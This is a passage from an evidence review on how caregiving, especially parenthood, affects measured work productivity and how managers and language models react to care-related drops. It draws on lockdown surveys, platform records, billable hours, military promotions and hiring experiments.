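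Nearly all of the fall in the parents' working time was in research, the work that counts most towards promotion. Time spent on other duties, such as teaching and administration, fell by only three minutes a day on average. Research is easier to postpone than a scheduled lecture. A manager who looked only at publications would therefore overestimate how much the parents' total work had fallen.

Deryugina and colleagues caution that less research time may not mean proportionately fewer results, because people may work more efficiently when time is short. Parents at HCL, by contrast, worked more hours to produce the same amount.

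Both surveys had very low response rates, 1.6% for Myers and colleagues and about 3% for Deryugina and colleagues. Myers and colleagues thought that people with strong feelings about their situation were more likely to answer, while Deryugina and colleagues worried about the opposite error, suspecting that the most overburdened parents had no time to respond. Neither team can tell which effect was larger. Because two separate samples agree, parents of young children probably did lose more research time, but exactly how much more is uncertain.

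Two other surveys found no such pattern. Young, McNair and colleagues (2026), in *Pandemic Shadows*, surveyed 467 faculty and research staff at a Canadian university in the summer of 2021. Having young children did not significantly change how productive people thought they had been. Women reported more conflict between work and family than men, and people with more conflict reported larger setbacks. *Differences in self-perception of productivity and mental health among the STEMM-field scientists*, a six-language survey of scientists, found that parents of children under 18 were no more worried about their productivity or careers than other respondents.

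These results are less contradictory than they look, partly because the early surveys asked about hours and the other two asked about perceptions and worries. A parent who works fewer hours may not feel behind if they have lowered their expectations. The six-language survey also grouped toddlers with 17-year-olds, which would dilute an effect that Deryugina and colleagues found mainly among parents of children under seven. The Canadian study is harder to discount, since it examined children under six separately and had a response rate of 34%. But it was small, covered one university and took place more than a year after the first closures.

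### What publication counts missed

*Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021) repeated the April 2020 survey in January 2021 with a new sample, giving 6,982 respondents across both rounds. The average loss of working time had shrunk from 7.1 hours a week to 2.2. Scientists reported only slightly fewer publications in 2020 than in 2019, and publication databases showed a broadly similar pattern.

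The number of new projects had fallen much further. About 9% of scientists started no new projects in 2019, compared with 27% in 2020. Among those who did no research on COVID-19, publications fell by 9%, submissions by 15% and new projects by 36%, or about one fewer project per person than the usual three a year. Among personal characteristics, being a woman and having young children were linked to the largest declines in new projects.

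A paper published in late 2020 usually reports work that began long before, so a count of that year's papers would have made many of these parents look fully recovered. The drop in output would appear later, perhaps in a review covering 2022 or 2023, when reviewers might no longer take school closures into account. The same delay could affect any job in which results lag well behind the work. A salesperson who stops looking for new clients while caring for a sick child can still close existing deals for months. Gao and colleagues warn universities against relying on short-term measures for this reason, although they note that scientists may have disagreed about what counts as a "new project".

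Counts of papers have another weakness as evidence about care: bibliographic databases don't record whether authors have children, so researchers usually compare women with men instead. *A Decade of GigaScience*, a review of women's position in science, describes one of the larger comparisons, in which Emil Madsen and colleagues followed 431,207 authors in biomedical and related fields and found that women published 17% less than men in 2019 and 24% less in 2020. The increase of seven percentage points is consistent with mothers losing more time, but most of the gap existed before the pandemic, and the data don't distinguish mothers from other women.

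A Brazilian survey that did ask about parenthood, reported in *Parenthood and science careers*, found that mothers had more difficulty continuing to submit papers during the pandemic, as did Black women, whether or not they had children.

### Little evidence on carers of adults

Almost all the evidence on caregiving in these studies concerns children. HCL's insurance data did not identify workers who were looking after an ill spouse or elderly parent, and the Microsoft surveys asked about childcare but not about caring for adults.

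Two surveys of scientists asked about elderly dependants. Myers and colleagues asked about dependants of any age, including those over 65, then used Lasso, a statistical method that keeps only the characteristics that clearly improve a prediction. Lasso dropped having a dependant over 65. This is weak evidence that such carers lost no additional research time, because the method could have dropped even a substantial effect if only a few respondents had an elderly dependant. The main results from Deryugina and colleagues cover only children.

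Carers of adults may not have fared like parents, so it would be unwise to fill the gap with findings about parents. Lockdown moved childcare into the home during working hours, but its effect on adult care depended on where the person lived. If an elderly father lived in another town, his daughter could no longer visit him, and her activity log would look normal or even unusually steady. If he had moved in with her, her log might look like that of a parent with a toddler.

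### From lockdown to ordinary times

The biggest difference between lockdown and ordinary home working is that the schools were shut. Gibbs and colleagues say that the effect on parents might be smaller when children are in class. The 18 additional minutes a day at HCL are therefore probably an overestimate for parents whose school-age children are on a normal timetable. They may be a better guide to days when the usual arrangements fail, such as during school holidays or when a child is ill.

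School closures and home working began in the same month. Comparing parents with non-parents removes the effect of problems that everyone shared, such as long video meetings, but it cannot show how much of the remaining gap came from working at home and how much from having no childcare. The Microsoft results suggest that the lack of childcare mattered more, since parents who had childcare reported fewer problems than people without children.

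In other ways, the lockdown data may understate what caregivers normally face. HCL's non-parents also became less productive, by 0.206 on the same scale, so parents fell behind colleagues whose own productivity was dropping. In an ordinary year, a caregiver's colleagues would be working at full speed, and the same slowdown would move her further down a leaderboard or ranked review. Managers in 2020 also knew why children were appearing on calls, but few will know that one employee's father has dementia.

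The HCL data also cover only five months of home working, ending in August 2020. The labour research institute IZA stressed in its summary of an earlier version of the study that the findings apply only to the first phase of home working. Parents may have found better routines later, or the additional 18 minutes a day may have worn them out.

The people in these studies were also better placed than most workers to absorb the disruption, because they were software engineers, programme managers and academics, mostly with salaries and some control over when they worked. A call-centre agent on fixed shifts could not have moved two hours of calls to ten at night, and a warehouse picker could not have worked from home. For workers like these, losing childcare would more often have meant missing a shift.

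Evidence from academia that does not centre on lockdown is mixed. In *Parenthood and care in academia*, Ruberto, Alesci and colleagues (2026) combined earlier studies of publication counts and found that the results varied too widely for an average to mean much. In their own survey, parents did not reliably publish less than non-parents once the researchers accounted for age, working conditions and care arrangements, and did not do worse on a standardised task either. But parents who did much more of the childcare than their partners felt they had lost more productivity. That last result comes from only about 100 parents and may reflect exhaustion as much as lost output, but it fits the Microsoft finding that the amount of care a parent has to provide is more informative than whether they have children.

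Lockdown data contain very little information about absence. Sick days at HCL fell during home working, presumably in part because people who would have stayed home to recover were already at home. A parent whose child had a fever could keep a laptop open and catch up later. In ordinary times, many caregivers have to take the day off, which lowers their score against an unadjusted target.

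## Work records and field experiments outside the lockdowns

The lockdown studies do not show whether parents' scores would have fallen with schools open. Records from an online labour platform, American law firms and the US Marine Corps help answer this because they come from ordinary years. Economists in India have also run experiments that randomly assigned people to work at home or in an office. Random assignment removes the problem that people who choose to work at home may differ from those who don't.

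### Interruptions and speed on Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where employers post small tasks, such as classifying a picture or transcribing a text, for a fixed payment each. Workers choose their own tasks and hours and can work from home. An employer sees the finished work, the time it took and the worker's ID code, but not the worker's sex. A pay gap between women and men on the platform is therefore unlikely to come from employers treating women worse.

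*The Gender Wage Gap in an Online Labour Market* (Adams-Prassl, Hara and colleagues, 2023) uses records from CrowdWorkers, a plug-in that workers installed to see their hourly earnings. From 2015 to 2017, the plug-in logged when each worker accepted and submitted each task. The researchers inferred workers' sex from their first names and kept the 1,805 workers whose names clearly indicated it. These workers had completed 1.6 million tasks.

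The study calculates hourly pay, a ratio metric, by dividing a task's payment by the time between accepting and submitting it. Women earned about 20% less per hour than men. They completed an average of 272 tasks a month, compared with 257 for men, and received similar payments, but they took 2.25 minutes per task, compared with 1.95 for men.

With payment, task type and experience held constant, the gap was 0.177 log points (about 16%). The researchers then controlled for how people arranged their work, mainly the length of the break before each task and the number of tasks already completed in the same session. A session ended when more than ten minutes passed between tasks. These controls cut the gap by about half, to 0.093 log points (9%), and it was no longer statistically significant.

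The controls have this effect because people worked more slowly after an interruption. The researchers compared each worker's tasks with that worker's other tasks and found that speed rose as a session went on and fell after a longer break. Interruptions slowed men as much as women, but women had more of them. Because the comparison is within each worker, the slowdown can't be explained by interrupted people being less able. But speed may also affect session length, since a worker who finds a quick batch of tasks has a good reason to keep going.

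This definition of hourly pay leaves out the pauses between tasks. An employer who divided output by a worker's total logged-in time would probably find a larger gap.

### Mothers, fathers and workers without children

In a follow-up survey, 711 of the workers said whether they had children. On average, mothers completed 80 fewer tasks per session than fathers and paused 1.33 minutes longer between tasks. At the median, the differences were 34 tasks and 0.6 minutes. Among workers without children, women and men did not differ significantly on either measure.

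The table shows how much less women earned per hour than men. The last two rows cover only survey respondents, and their figures come from an earlier version of the paper by Adams-Prassl (2021).

| Group | Gap before controls for breaks and sessions | Gap after these controls |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 16% | 9% (not significant) |
| Batch tasks only | 16% | 9% (not significant) |
| One-off tasks only | 3% (not significant) | 2% (not significant) |
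| Workers with children | 29% | 18% |
| Workers without children | 9% (not significant) | About zero |

Adams-Prassl and colleagues conclude that the gap is confined to workers with children. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the last two rows. The 9% gap among people without children could be chance or a real gap that the survey was too small to confirm. If the gap were the same in both groups, chance alone would produce a difference this large between them about one time in ten.

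The gap is also between mothers and fathers rather than between parents and non-parents. People with children earned only about 3% less per hour than people without, after controlling for sex, age, education, health and employment, and the difference was not significant. An employer who compared all parents with all non-parents might therefore miss even a large gap between mothers and fathers. At HCL, by contrast, the additional fall in parents' output per hour seems to have come mainly from fathers.

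The survey results provide little information about people who care for adults, although some also use the platform. A worker in an earlier survey valued being able to help a disabled husband and still earn money.

### Batch tasks, one-off tasks and quality

A worker can take a long time to submit a task because she worked slowly or because she left it open while she settled a baby. The plug-in recorded only when the worker accepted and submitted each task, so controls for breaks between tasks can't account for interruptions during a task. Adams-Prassl and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing batch tasks with one-off tasks.

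When an employer has 1,000 similar pictures to classify, it posts them as a batch. A worker who submits one goes straight to the next and gets faster with practice. Workers have little chance to get faster at one-off tasks such as surveys.

The gap was 16% for batch tasks and close to zero for one-off tasks. If women's times were longer only because they left tasks open, the gap should appear in both types. It might even be larger for one-off tasks, which took 6.67 minutes on average, compared with 1.97 for batch tasks, and so left more time for an interruption. This suggests that interruptions actually slowed women's work by breaking the rhythm of repetitive tasks.

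The test isn't conclusive, partly because only about 2% of the tasks were one-off. Workers also sometimes accepted a new task before submitting the previous one, so the times recorded for the two tasks overlapped. When the researchers dropped these tasks, the gap shrank from 0.177 to 0.122 log points, so some of the original gap may have been an error in measuring time.

If the main explanation is right, a caregiver's score depends partly on the kind of work she does. A claims handler who closes dozens of nearly identical claims a day would lose more when her child's school calls than a colleague who writes a different report each week.

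Faster workers may also make more mistakes, and the researchers could not measure the quality of the 1.6 million tasks. Instead, they compared the length of men's and women's written answers in the follow-up survey, which did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence about quality, since a long answer can be careless. They note that male Uber drivers drive faster than female ones, which may put passengers at greater risk. A score based on trips per hour would reward the faster drivers despite any added risk.

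### Billable hours and young children

Working slowly lowers hourly pay on Mechanical Turk, but it can raise a lawyer's score at an American law firm. Lawyers record the time they spend on each case, often with time-tracking software, and the firm charges clients by the hour. Most firms set an annual target for these billable hours and use them to decide bonuses. The annual total is a volume metric that counts time instead of finished work. A lawyer who drafts a contract in two hours therefore scores lower than one who takes three. Partners can discount hours they consider inadequate, and 13% of the lawyers in one national survey said this had happened to them in the previous year.

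*Gender Gaps in Performance* (Azmat and Ferrer, 2016) used that survey, which followed lawyers who qualified in 2000. In 2006, men billed 1,826 hours on average and women 1,677. Having a child under four reduced women's billing by about 200 hours a year but did not significantly reduce men's. At $200 an hour, the median rate for associates (lawyers who are not yet partners), the firm loses about $40,000 a year in fees.

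Young children made no difference to revenue from new clients, the other measure that firms commonly use. Azmat and Ferrer suggest that this revenue depends more on reputation and referrals than on hours. A mother could therefore miss her target on one measure and do as well as before on the other. Men brought in more than twice as much new revenue as women, but this gap was linked to men's stronger ambition to become partners, not to children.

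Mothers probably billed less because they worked fewer hours, not because they worked less efficiently. Across the whole sample, women worked no longer than men for each hour they billed. Azmat and Ferrer did not report this comparison separately for mothers, but if the result holds for mothers too, dividing billed hours by hours worked would remove most of the penalty.

Azmat and Ferrer found no dip in women's hours worked, earnings or client revenue in the years before a first birth. This suggests that another possible explanation, that women have children when their careers are already going badly, is wrong. Mothers' education and background did not predict lower performance either. The lawyers reported their own hours, but figures from firms show similar patterns.

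Lower billed hours and client revenue together explained about 40% of the gap between men and women in reaching partnership 12 years after law school. That figure covers all women, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the years when lawyers have young children.

### Marines' scores and promotions after a birth

In *Baby Bumps in the Road*, Healy and Heissel (2026) followed new parents in the US Marines month by month as they stayed in the same job. This was possible because Marines sign contracts that usually last three or four years, so they can't easily leave or go part-time. A study of lawyers, for example, may miss those who do so after a bad year.

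The Marine Corps also relies heavily on scores. Marines take two fitness tests a year, supervisors rate them at least annually, and many take shooting tests. Junior Marines earn points for these results, their education and their length of service, and move up a rank automatically once they have enough.

The details come from a working paper version, Healy and Heissel (2024), which uses records from 2010 to 2019. The researchers matched each of 2,492 first-time mothers with up to five childless women of the same rank and length of service. They gave each childless woman an imaginary childbirth date and compared how the two groups' results changed.

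The Corps exempted women from fitness tests during pregnancy and for six months after the birth. Eight months after the birth, mothers' fitness scores were 0.50 standard deviations lower than expected from their matches' results. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of that size moves someone from the middle of the ranking to about the 31st percentile. The gap was 0.29 after a year and 0.18 after two. Supervisors' ratings of mothers were 0.17 lower one month after the birth and 0.18 lower after a year, but by two years the difference was no longer significant. Fathers' fitness scores were 0.12 lower in the first month and recovered fully within two years.

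Mothers' promotions did not catch up with those of their matches. One month after the birth, mothers had received 0.03 fewer promotions on average, and after two years they had received 0.09 fewer, or about 7% of the 1.31 promotions that the matched women received over the whole period. A temporary fall in scores could cause a lasting delay, because a Marine who earns fewer points this year reaches the next rank later even if her scores recover. Mothers also received less job training, although the size of that gap depends on how the researchers modelled it.

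It is unclear how much of the drop comes from caring for the baby, because pregnancy and birth affect fitness directly. Fathers don't have to recover from childbirth, so Healy and Heissel suggest that their brief dip may come from sleepless nights and other demands of care. Mothers entitled to 18 weeks of paid leave did not have significantly smaller drops than those entitled to six. Many civilian jobs don't require timed runs, so the findings may not apply to them.

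Healy and Heissel also studied men without children who had an injury or illness that restricted their duties. After two years, these men had received 0.07 fewer promotions than their matches, close to the figure for mothers, and their fitness scores and ratings were also lower. Bias against mothers is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Supervisors might still mark down anyone who had been unable to do their full duties, which would affect women more often.

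### Home and office typists in Chennai

Although researchers can't randomize who has children, they can randomize where people work. In *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development*, Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023) set up a data-entry business in Chennai, in southern India, and studied 235 workers hired for eight weeks. Applicants said whether they preferred to work at home or in the office, and a lottery then determined where they worked.

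Everyone had the same laptop, the same tasks and a 35-hour week, but people at home could choose their own hours. The business resembled a scored workplace in other ways. Software recorded typing, errors and idle time, and the home workers' laptop cameras took a picture every 15 minutes to check that nobody else was doing the work. Workers had a weekly target, and anyone who missed the target or the required hours for three weeks lost their contract.

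The main measure was correct entries per minute, which was 18% lower at home than in the office. About two thirds of the difference was present on the first day, and the rest developed because people at home learned more slowly.

These workers were about 25 years old on average, and only around 16 of the 235 reported family care responsibilities. Working from home can therefore substantially lower measured speed even in a group with few caregivers. An employer whose caregivers score poorly at home should compare them with other employees who work at home before attributing the low scores to caregiving.

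Letting people choose where they work can make the comparison even more misleading. Those who preferred home typed 12% faster than the others in tests before the job started, but they lost more speed at home, 27% compared with 13%. If the early lead carried over to the job, and someone who preferred the office scored 100 there, someone who preferred home would score 112 in the office but only 82 at home. An employer who gave everyone their choice would see scores of 100 and 82, and might conclude that the home workers were less able, even though they would have been faster in the office.

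Atkin and colleagues found that the tendency to choose the place where one does worse was especially strong among workers with children or other family care responsibilities. They suggest that women with good care arrangements tended to choose the office, while those without chose home and then faced distractions there. This fits the Microsoft surveys, in which access to childcare mattered more than having a child. But across all women with care responsibilities, the effect of home working was indistinguishable from zero. The trial included so few caregivers that neither result is reliable.

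Working from home doesn't always reduce output. Atkin and colleagues contrast their trial with an earlier experiment at a large Chinese travel agency, where employees became more productive when they worked at home four days a week. About a third of the gain came from having a quieter place to make customer calls. The employees had volunteered and had at least six months' experience at the company, and they were required to have a private room at home. Many parents of toddlers would not have had such a quiet place to work.

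### Who takes a job they can do at home

The Chennai trial accepted only people who said they would work either at home or in the office. In an early round, however, 40 of the 50 people who preferred home but were assigned to the office quit as soon as they found out. The researchers solved this problem by offering a bonus worth about a week's pay to anyone who completed the first week. Two other trials in India directly studied the decision to take a job by making job offers to women who had no paid work.

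*Bringing Work Home* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2024) reports an experiment in West Bengal, in eastern India. The researchers offered short-term, piece-rate data-entry jobs to women in 1,670 households and varied how flexible the jobs were. Only 15% of women took an office job, but 48% took one they could do from home while looking after children. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in trials of anti-poverty policies, 69% of the women had never worked for pay and 48% were caring for a young child.

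Working from home reduced the women's speed by 20% and their accuracy by 4%, according to a 2025 summary by Ho. The three researchers attribute the lower productivity to interruptions that broke the women's flow. Adams-Prassl and colleagues gave the same explanation for batch tasks, but here there is experimental evidence that working at home caused a loss.

Speed fell by 20% in West Bengal, close to the 18% in Chennai, even though caregivers were much more common in West Bengal. This may mean that most of the loss comes from being at home and that caring for a child adds little, but the two trials used different tasks and hired very different people, which could easily hide an additional effect of care.

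Women turned down office jobs for reasons besides childcare. In a trial for *What Works for Her*, Jalota and Ho (2024) recruited 3,200 married women in Mumbai who had no paid work. They offered each woman a job at home or in an office, at one of three wage levels. The offices admitted only women, allowed them to bring children and were a five-minute walk away.

Even so, Ho reports that only 27% took the office job, while 56% took the home job. Wages that would have doubled a household's income raised take-up by just 8 percentage points. In a follow-up experiment, requiring women to check in at the office for two minutes a day reduced take-up of the home job by a quarter. Such a short visit would hardly disrupt childcare, so Jalota and Ho conclude that the expectation that women should stay at home also keeps them from taking jobs outside it. Where that expectation is weaker, home working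 might attract fewer additional women.

### More workers at a lower measured speed

The West Bengal results support the idea that work that fits around care attracts more caregivers but lowers measured speed. Suppose an employer offers an office job to 100 women like those in the trial and a home job to another 100, and everyone who accepts works the same hours. The office job attracts 15 women, and if each produces 100 units of work, the total is 1,500. The home job attracts 48 women who produce 80 units each, for a total of 3,840. The employer gets more than two and a half times as much work from the home job, but average output per hour is 20% lower.

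This calculation leaves out the small loss of accuracy. It also assumes that the women who would accept only the home job are as capable as those who would accept either, though they may be more or less capable. But they would have to be much slower for the total to fall below 1,500.

A manager who looked only at average output per hour would think the home job had failed. At a company that offers only office jobs, a manager might see no care-related drop, because many of the women who would have had lower scores never joined. So a small gap in scores between caregivers and other workers can mean that a workplace suits caregivers, or that it has hired only caregivers with plenty of help at home.

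The contract determines who bears the loss when a worker is slower. Employers on Mechanical Turk and in West Bengal paid by the piece, so a slower worker earned less per hour but didn't cost them more in wages. An employer who pays by the hour gets less work for the same wage. Under a fixed target like the one in Chennai, a slow worker can lose her job.

An employer that dismisses people for slow work at home could also lose future office staff. Trying paid work at home made the women in West Bengal 5 percentage points more likely to take up less flexible jobs two to three months later.

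## How managers, language models and employers act on a care-related drop

A care-related drop is a fall in a worker's measured output or score during a period of caregiving, whatever its cause. The worker loses money or a job only if someone acts on the drop. A manager who knows that the claims handler's father had an operation might ignore her 80%. Another might take the drop as proof that people with families aren't committed. Researchers have mostly studied these reactions by asking people to judge fictional workers who differ only in family status.

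### The same drop for a mother and a father

One experiment closely resembles the claims handler's situation. In *Workplace Productivity*, Yavorsky, Qian and Glauber (2025) asked 975 US managers what pay, promotions and other rewards they would recommend for a parent. In some versions the parent's productivity had fallen because of childcare problems outside the parent's control, and in others it had risen or stayed the same.

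Managers recommended lower rewards for parents whose productivity had fallen, and the penalty was larger for mothers than for fathers. The difference seems to have come mainly from male managers, who penalised fathers less than female managers did. Male managers did not treat a father's lower productivity as evidence that he was less competent, committed or interested in promotion.

The finding about male managers comes from exploratory analyses, which are more likely than a planned test to turn up a chance pattern. The evidence for the larger penalty for mothers is stronger. That penalty means an employer could give two parents the same score, computed the same way, and still treat them differently.

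### Mothers and childless women with equal records

Some evaluators give mothers lower ratings even when their work has not suffered. In the best-known experiment, *Getting a Job*, Correll, Benard and Paik (2007) had 188 American students rate two applicants for a marketing job. The students believed that the applicants were real and that their ratings would influence the hiring decision. The applicants were the same sex and race and had equally strong résumés, but one was a parent. The only signs of this were a role in a parent-teacher association and a line in a recruiter's memo naming two children.

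| Average rating | Mothers | Childless women | Fathers | Childless men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More committed than this share of colleagues | 67.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% | 74.2% |
| Starting salary | $137,000 | $148,000 | $150,000 | $144,000 |
| Recommended for hire | 47% | 84% | 73% | 62% |
| Percentile needed on a management test | 72.4 | 67.9 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Days a month they could be late or leave early | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

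All the differences between mothers and childless women were statistically significant. Lower ratings for competence and commitment accounted for 31% to 46% of the penalty, depending on the outcome. Correll and colleagues suggest that some raters may also have thought mothers should be at home, however good they were at the job.

Because the participants were students rather than employers, the researchers also sent 1,276 applications to 638 employers who had advertised marketing and business jobs in a large north-eastern US city. Childless women received callbacks for 6.6% of their applications and mothers for 3.1%. If about half the applications were from women, those rates mean roughly 21 callbacks for childless women and 10 for mothers, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Fathers did no worse than childless men.

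Newer studies conflict on whether the penalty persists. El Haj (2025), in *What explains the motherhood penalty in hiring?*, reports that 452 recruiters in Flanders expected mothers to miss work more often, be less ambitious and flexible, and be more reluctant to work overtime. These expectations reduced mothers' chances of getting the job, while fathers were largely unaffected. But *The motherhood penalty might be fading*, from the US business school UNC Kenan-Flagler, describes experiments that found a "parenthood boost" in workplace evaluations, which may favour white parents over Black parents.

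Part of the disagreement may come from how the experiments present parenthood. Correll and colleagues expected bias to be strongest when a rater compares a parent directly with a non-parent and little else separates them. If they are right, an experiment that changes many details at once, or shows one person at a time, would find less bias. Managers choosing which of two similar people to promote are in much the same position as the students.

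### Home workers with children

A manager who knows that someone works from home may draw conclusions from that alone. *Managerial (dis)preferences towards employees working from home* (Kasperska, Matysiak and Cukrowska-Torzewska, 2024) reports an experiment with 937 UK managers in the second half of 2022. Each manager saw three pairs of invented employees and chose one from each pair for promotion, a pay rise and training. The profiles varied in seven ways, including sex, number of children and days worked at home. Half of the pairs included a performance rating. The main analysis uses the 2,804 profiles without one, to test what managers assume when they lack that information.

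Managers were 10.7% less likely to choose a fully remote worker than an office worker for promotion, and 9.4% less likely to choose one for a pay rise. The disadvantage was almost as large for people who worked from home two days a week. It affected fathers, childless men and, to a lesser extent, childless women, but not mothers. However, fully remote mothers had a lower chance of training than mothers in the office.

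Kasperska and colleagues suggest that British managers see childcare as a good reason for a mother to work from home, and may expect her to work harder in return. They did not test either explanation. The penalty also depended on how used managers were to home working. It disappeared for promotion and pay in teams where more than 80% of people worked from home at least one day a week, and among managers who often worked from home themselves.

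Managers in Singapore, however, rated remote workers lower on commitment, productivity, team spirit and promotion prospects, whatever their sex and family status, in *Revisiting Flexibility Stigma*, an experiment with a national sample. The penalty was again smaller for mothers than for fathers and childless workers. It was larger when the employer presented remote work as a policy for parents, according to King's College London's *Remote working policies aimed at parents raises questions around productivity*. Managers might react the same way if an employer describes an adjusted target as a concession to parents, though the experiment did not cover targets.

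Fathers do well in some of these studies and badly in others. American students rated them above childless men, and American managers excused a period of poor performance caused by childcare. In Britain and Singapore, fathers were penalised for working from home. Fathers may be penalised for visibly changing their working pattern rather than for being fathers, but the studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

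### Can objective metrics protect caregivers?

Whether a productivity score can restrain a biased manager depends on why he discriminates. In statistical discrimination, a manager who lacks information about an individual relies on beliefs about the group. He might assume that a mother will be absent a lot, and a record showing that she wasn't should change his mind. Correll and colleagues argue for a different mechanism, status-based discrimination, in which the manager has the information but judges mothers by a stricter standard. If a father and a mother each leave early twice in a month, he might assume that the father went to meet a client and the mother went to fetch her children, so more data about departure times would not help her.

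There is good evidence that information helps. Before the main experiment, Correll and colleagues gave the two résumés to 60 other students without mentioning children, and these students rated them about equally. A formula that doesn't use family status also rates people without that information. Employers can easily check the Flemish recruiters' beliefs about absence and overtime against the records of someone already in the job. In the experiment by Yavorsky and colleagues, parents whose productivity held steady or rose received better recommendations than those whose productivity fell, so managers did consider the work.

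Other results suggest that this protection is limited. The résumés in *Getting a Job* already contained measured achievements, such as a 10% increase in a division's sales, and mothers still did worse. The students also set mothers a higher pass mark on the management test. A score at the 70th percentile would have met the average pass mark for childless women but not the one for mothers. HR Grapevine (2025), a trade publication, describes research in which managers did not at first penalise mothers for working from home, but reacted badly on learning that a mother performed only as well as her office-based counterpart. They seemed to think she owed them more in return for the flexibility. If so, an average score could leave a mother worse off than no score.

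The University of New Mexico's business school (UNM, 2026) gives an anecdote consistent with this. A researcher behind a study that found a "motherhood advantage" at work showed the findings to company managers, who remained sceptical and cited concerns about commitment. The researchers still recommend judging people by results instead of late-night availability or time in the office.

The strongest evidence against relying on metrics comes from fund managers, whose investment results measure performance unusually clearly. Ginzinger, Li and colleagues (2025) found that mothers' careers in the industry suffered long after their measured performance had recovered from a dip around childbirth. The women with the largest dips were no more likely than other mothers to leave the industry, lose a leadership position or have their investment responsibilities reduced, which suggests that employers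 were not simply responding to the numbers. Women who had been top performers before the birth suffered about as much as the rest.

Some of these women may have chosen to step back, so the results don't prove that employers were biased. But they show that a good record did not prevent the penalty, even in a job where performance is very well documented. The study also illustrates the danger of activity metrics. During pregnancy, the fund managers made about half as many company visits, while their portfolios' total risk did not change.

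An employer could take the decision away from managers, for instance by automatically paying a bonus to everyone who scores above 95%. That would end the difference in treatment between mothers and fathers with equal scores. But if the difference exists because male managers are lenient towards fathers, the rule would remove it by treating fathers more harshly, without helping mothers. It would also stop managers from excusing a score of 80% that was due entirely to approved leave.

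Metrics help most when a caregiver's measured output has stayed steady and her manager would otherwise have guessed that it had dropped. When the metric falls because of leave or missing records, it gives a biased manager an apparently neutral reason for a decision he might have made anyway.

### Language models and care gaps

When a manager uses a language model to draft a review, the model's reaction to a care-related drop matters too. Early tests used job applications instead of reviews. Researchers at New York University collected 334 résumés, added details such as a pregnancy or a gap for maternity or paternity leave, and tested the chatbots Bard and Claude on them. NYU's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* states the university's conclusion in its title. Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents* describes a similar test in which ChatGPT rated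 strong CVs, half of which included a gap for parental leave. These tests showed that a model could react to a care gap, but AI companies have since replaced the models several times.

In the more recent *BiasLab* study, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to agree or disagree with statements about work, and with mirror-image versions of those statements, in 12 languages. The results seem reassuring, since all ten leaned towards the view that candidates with employment gaps are as capable as those without. They also favoured remote work over office work.

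These answers may be a poor guide to how a model treats an actual candidate. The models in *BiasLab* also favoured female managers and older workers, but other tests have found the opposite tendency when models make decisions about individuals. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports that models recommended salaries averaging $2,408 more for men than for equivalent women when the prompt stated the candidate's sex. In a further 80,000 queries, four models also recommended higher salaries for men when only a first name indicated sex, though the gap varied greatly between models.

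*Monocultural Biases*, by Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and their decisions became more alike. If models shared a bias against care gaps, a caregiver turned down by one employer's software would probably be turned down by other employers' software too. Neither study tested for such a bias or used the same set of models as *BiasLab*, but together they suggest that a model's answers to general questions about a group should be given little weight.

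No published test of a 2025 or 2026 language model appears to have varied a worker's caregiving duties in a performance review. Results from résumé tests don't transfer easily, because a résumé gap has already ended, whereas caregiving may have lowered the figures the model has to interpret in a review.

Such a test would also need an unusual design. The standard method is to change one personal detail and count any change in the output as bias. This works for comparing a mother with a father, but not for leave, which a good reviewer should take into account. For example, a manager might give a model the claims handler's figures, 128 tasks against a target of 160, and add that she took 32 hours of approved leave to look after her father. A draft that calls her performance 20% below target is wrong, even if the model would write the same about anyone with those figures. The standard test would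 flag a draft that correctly recognises that she completed one task per available hour, because the leave changed the result. A useful test would check both whether the model marks her down for being a caregiver and whether it ignores her leave.

### Reports of scoring in use

Experiments show how people treat invented workers, but the evidence on real workers is mostly journalism. A 2022 New York Times investigation reported that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked the productivity of individual workers. UnitedHealth, a health insurance group, recorded social workers as idle while they talked to patients in drug treatment centres, because they weren't typing, and low keyboard activity could reduce a worker's bonus.

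This is strong evidence that employers use activity metrics to decide pay and that the metrics miss real work. A parent who reads a file on paper beside a sick child could also be wrongly counted as idle. But the social workers appeared idle because of the kind of work they did, not because of caregiving at home.

Neither the account of the pharmacist Lannie Duong nor that of the Shipt worker in Michigan concerns caregiving duties, and the worker is the only source for each.

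Court cases can provide firmer evidence, because a judge hears both sides and can require the employer to explain how it set a target. American courts have heard cases about employers that kept a full target for someone on leave, and an Italian court ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo over a ranking that ignored riders' reasons for missing shifts. But courts examine only the cases people bring, and a caregiver who never learns that a score cost her a bonus is unlikely to sue.

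Advocacy groups and researchers often cite such cases to argue that automated scoring penalises caregivers. The argument is plausible, since a worker whose output drops because of caregiving will score lower if the target isn't adjusted. But a few cases aren't enough to establish how often employers leave targets unadjusted, or how often they then punish the worker.

### The missing link between care, scores and decisions

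No published study appears to follow caregivers from an automated productivity score to a decision about their pay or dismissal, though several cover part of that process.

| Study | Information on care | Measure of work | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCL (Gibbs and colleagues) | Children on company health insurance | Software records of hours and output | Supervisors' ratings, but not pay or dismissal |
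| Mechanical Turk (Adams-Prassl and colleagues) | Survey answers about children | Software records of time per task | Pay per task, with no manager judging a score |
| US Marines (Healy and Heissel) | First births | Fitness and shooting tests, supervisors' ratings | Promotion, partly automatic |
| Fund managers (Ginzinger and colleagues) | Childbirth | Investment performance | Leadership positions, responsibilities and exits |
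| US managers (Yavorsky and colleagues) | Childcare problems, in invented cases | A described change in productivity | Recommended rewards, with no real consequences |

The evidence on Marines comes closest to showing a complete chain, but their points come largely from physical tests and human ratings, not from monitoring software. All five studies concern children, so there is even less evidence about workers looking after a parent or an ill spouse.

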